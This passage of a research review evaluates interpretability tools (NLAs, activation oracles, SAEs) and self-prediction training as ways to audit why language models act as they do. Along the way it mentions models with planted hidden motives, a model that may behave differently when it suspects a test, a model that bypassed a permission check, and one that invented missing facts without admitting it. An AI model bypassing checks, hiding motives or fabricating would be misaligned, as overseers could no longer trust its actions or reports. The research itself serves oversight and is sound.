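The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the test with two other predictors:

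| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with a second target, Qwen3-8B, either, whether or not it reasoned in writing. For short transcripts, the researchers gave Opus the NLA's description of every token, which made no difference. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help.

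### What the descriptions left out

The tools did affect Opus's answers. With the NLA, it switched its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards saying that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Across the 682 true and 612 false claims, accuracy went from about 73% to about 72%.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but rarely stated that the feature caused the behaviour. In a sample of 479 true claims, a judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but these mostly repeated information Opus already had. Adding them to its predictions from the transcript raised the score by 0.001.

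A description can be useful for what it doesn't mention. Gemma recommended the model MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Opus was judging the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. None of the NLA's descriptions mentioned MiniLM's limitation, so Opus correctly lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25.

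The same kind of inference failed when a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. But changing it eliminated the behaviour. Without the NLA, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

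### Does the test favour the transcript?

These results seem to conflict with those of the auditing game in which an NLA helped agents find Haiku 3.5's hidden motive. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted secrets are easier to find because they add content to the activations that doesn't belong in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE, the cause is always something in the prompt, where any reader can see it.

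Sam Marks, one of the researchers, wrote in a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that he had thought the tools might help and that the result lowered his opinion of them. But he expects them to be most useful where experiments on the prompt are hard. For example, a model might avoid killing someone in a simulation only because it suspects it is being tested. Checking this would require a scenario that offers the same opportunity but looks real, which is very difficult to write.

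That is a reasonable defence, though claims about a model's beliefs often contain a prediction too. In their summary for Anthropic's blog, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an audit finding that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the check without that belief. They also point out that most of Anthropic's published case studies lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript.

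Another defence of translators is that they suggest causes for auditors to test. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether this requires a translator, using four cases from the original NLA paper: the Russian replies, the rigged calculation, the planned rhyme and the answer thrashing. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses at the cause, ten times each. For every case and both models, the NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. An auditor would also still have to find out which guess was right, but the tools failed to help with that too.

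### Training a model to predict itself

The same data can train a model to answer questions about its own behaviour without a translator. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B their own transcripts and trained them to predict whether a given edit would have changed what they did. Both models improved considerably on new investigations, coming within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 got from the same transcripts.

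The trained models also improved on questions about planted hints, which weren't in the training data. In one test, a user gave an opinion on a moral dilemma, and the model had to predict whether its verdict would change if the opinion were removed. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of the cases where it hadn't.

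To test whether the models were drawing on privileged information, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. The training therefore seems to have taught the models what Qwen or Llama tends to do, which another model can learn equally well. Karvonen and colleagues don't rule out that more data would give a model an advantage in predicting itself.

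*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports such an advantage. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, partly with CHIVE's method, to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role called the observer. On tests that included flattery, lying and cheating, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access.

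That gap is misleadingly large. A more capable outside model scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts, with none of this training, so the two comparison models were either poor monitors to begin with or learned badly from the data. Comparing the observer with the outside model is more informative, and the observer's lead over that model disappeared when both reasoned before answering.

### Descriptions that beat the text

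Bazzani and Mossing found a task where descriptions do help. They had Qwen3-8B guess one of three things about a writer:

- the age group of a blogger (three groups);
- the period in which a book was written, between 1700 and 1920 (three periods);
- the native language of someone writing an essay in English (nine languages).

Qwen received either the text or an NLA's descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in that text. The researchers worded each question in 32 ways, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

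This may sound as if the activations contain something that the text doesn't, but they can't contain more about the writer. The target computes its activation $h$ from the text $T$, and the verbalizer writes the description $Z$ from $h$. If $Y$ is the writer's age group and $I(Y;\cdot)$ measures how much something reveals about it, then

$$I(Y; Z) \le I(Y; h) \le I(Y; T)$$

Denamganaï proves this for facts that the text determines, and the same argument applies here unless the model has memorised something about the writer, such as the date of a famous novel. The inequality limits what the description contains, but not how easy it is to use. A weak reader can miss signs of an 18th-century style in the text but understand a description that mentions them. Opus 4.8 did much better from the text than Qwen did from the descriptions, which fits this explanation.

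The verbalizer may also have learned from a better reader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. During its warm start, it imitated descriptions that Sonnet wrote after reading the texts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sharp early rise in scores came during reinforcement learning, when the verbalizer was no longer imitating Sonnet.

When a secret has been trained into the target's weights, its activations can reveal something that its transcript doesn't because, as Denamganaï notes, activations also depend on the weights. This is why translators could find the hidden words in Taboo, and why the transcript doesn't limit what they can find in a model with a planted motive.

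### A test for fabrication, and a better NLA

An auditor would also want to know whether a model is aware that it is making something up. To test this, Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 clerical tasks that were impossible because a necessary tool was broken. They kept the cases in which Qwen invented the missing fact and didn't admit it. A judge then looked for phrases such as "mock license records" in descriptions of the invented passage. The judge raised a false alarm about 1% of the time on honest transcripts.

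The results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs. There was also no comparison with a reader of the transcript, who might have noticed the broken tool and drawn the same conclusion.

For their other tests, Bazzani and Mossing combined three changes to the standard NLA. The first was the 28-layer input described earlier, and the second was a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions. The weights come from a small attention layer that learns which positions matter, and adding the average helped with dating books. The third change was a reward for true claims in a final 50 steps, after the usual 500. Opus compared each description with the text and with four possible continuations, and gave it a score $s$ from 1 to 9. The verbalizer's reward then changed by

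$$0.0213 \times \frac{s - 5}{4}$$

This number is small, but it accounted for about half of the variation in reward between descriptions of the same activation. The share of true claims rose substantially, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added by steering.

With this kind of reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly by saying less. For example, one text announced an event for students of Korean and mentioned Cornell. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the NLA trained with this reward throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". Opus was instructed to give vague statements almost no credit, but wrong details lowered the score a lot, so hedging was safer.

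The combined changes improved most scores, but not those for bloggers' ages or hints. Bazzani and Mossing's explanation for why long training made NLAs worse at dating books is that other details help reconstruction more, and one of their side experiments supports this. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read the activations of those 12 tokens reached about 0.8, and its descriptions typically quoted about 11 tokens in a row. If copying recent words can achieve most of the reconstruction score, training does little to preserve a remark about the book's period.

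### Mathematics without written working

In their mathematics test, Bazzani and Mossing checked only whether a description named a plausible method, which a verbalizer might guess from the type of problem. They cite a similar test by Hu and Greenblatt, who looked for the reasoning itself. Hu and Greenblatt gave open models about 900 easy competition problems and made them answer immediately. They had NLAs describe the activation just before the answer and graded the descriptions with several copies of Opus 4.7. The table shows the results for the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma-3-27B and Llama 3.3 70B each solved 45.

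| Share of descriptions that | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Single it out from other numbers | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least hint at reasoning that leads to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resemble a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best descriptions, Gemma's for the slope of a line through two points, gave the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. But it is easier to invent convincing reasoning for a right answer than for a wrong one, so we would also expect the pattern in the table if the verbalizer recovered parts of the problem and made up the rest.

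Hu and Greenblatt couldn't rule out that the NLAs' descriptions were guesses based on the problem. They had Sonnet 4.6 make up descriptions from the problems alone, and the reconstructor did as well with the best of ten as with the real description. The NLAs were also too imprecise to track small details. When only the price of a can of soup varied, all three NLAs reconstructed the activations less accurately than the average would have (an FVE below zero). An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B may have been solving problems itself instead of reporting the target's reasoning. When it could read the activations for the problem, it often wrote out a correct solution even though the target's answer was badly wrong.

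An NLA's description seemed to explain one of Gemma's mistakes, but two other results cast doubt on that explanation. Gemma had to find the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. When the researchers removed this from the description and steered Gemma with the difference between the two versions, it answered 6. However, Opus easily guessed the same mistake without the description, and steering with a vector from a different problem also corrected Gemma about 17% of the time. Apparently, some of Gemma's answers were so unstable that almost any disturbance could change them.

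### Where the information goes missing

The CHIVE results alone don't show why the translators failed. The activations may not contain the causes of the behaviour, or the translators may miss them. A strong reader may also already get nearly everything useful from the transcript. That probably explains part of the result, but a score of 0.81 still leaves room for improvement. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap could be closed without running the experiment.

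Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a version of the black-square test in which the square marked the right answer to 30 multiple-choice questions, then a wrong answer to the last one. Sometimes Qwen chose the wrong answer because of the square, and sometimes it would have chosen it anyway, which the researchers checked by removing the square. A judge then used a description of the activation at the final square to try to tell the two cases apart. Neither longer training nor the improved NLA raised the judge's score, so the researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

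Denamganaï found otherwise in a similar test with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A linear probe could tell from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, so the activation contained that information, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. A judge recovered little from them once it could no longer rely on its own knowledge of the right answers. An activation oracle's output didn't help much either, but the oracle was only asked to describe the text, and asking it directly about the hint might have worked better.

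A probe has the advantage of training on hundreds of examples of the same question, whereas an NLA's training rewards mentioning a cause only when that helps rebuild the activation. Karvonen and colleagues therefore suggest training translators on CHIVE's data. A higher score wouldn't by itself show that the translator had learned to read causes from activations, since Llama learned to predict Qwen's behaviour without seeing any activations. Testing this would require comparing the translator with a second model trained on the same claims with only the transcript.
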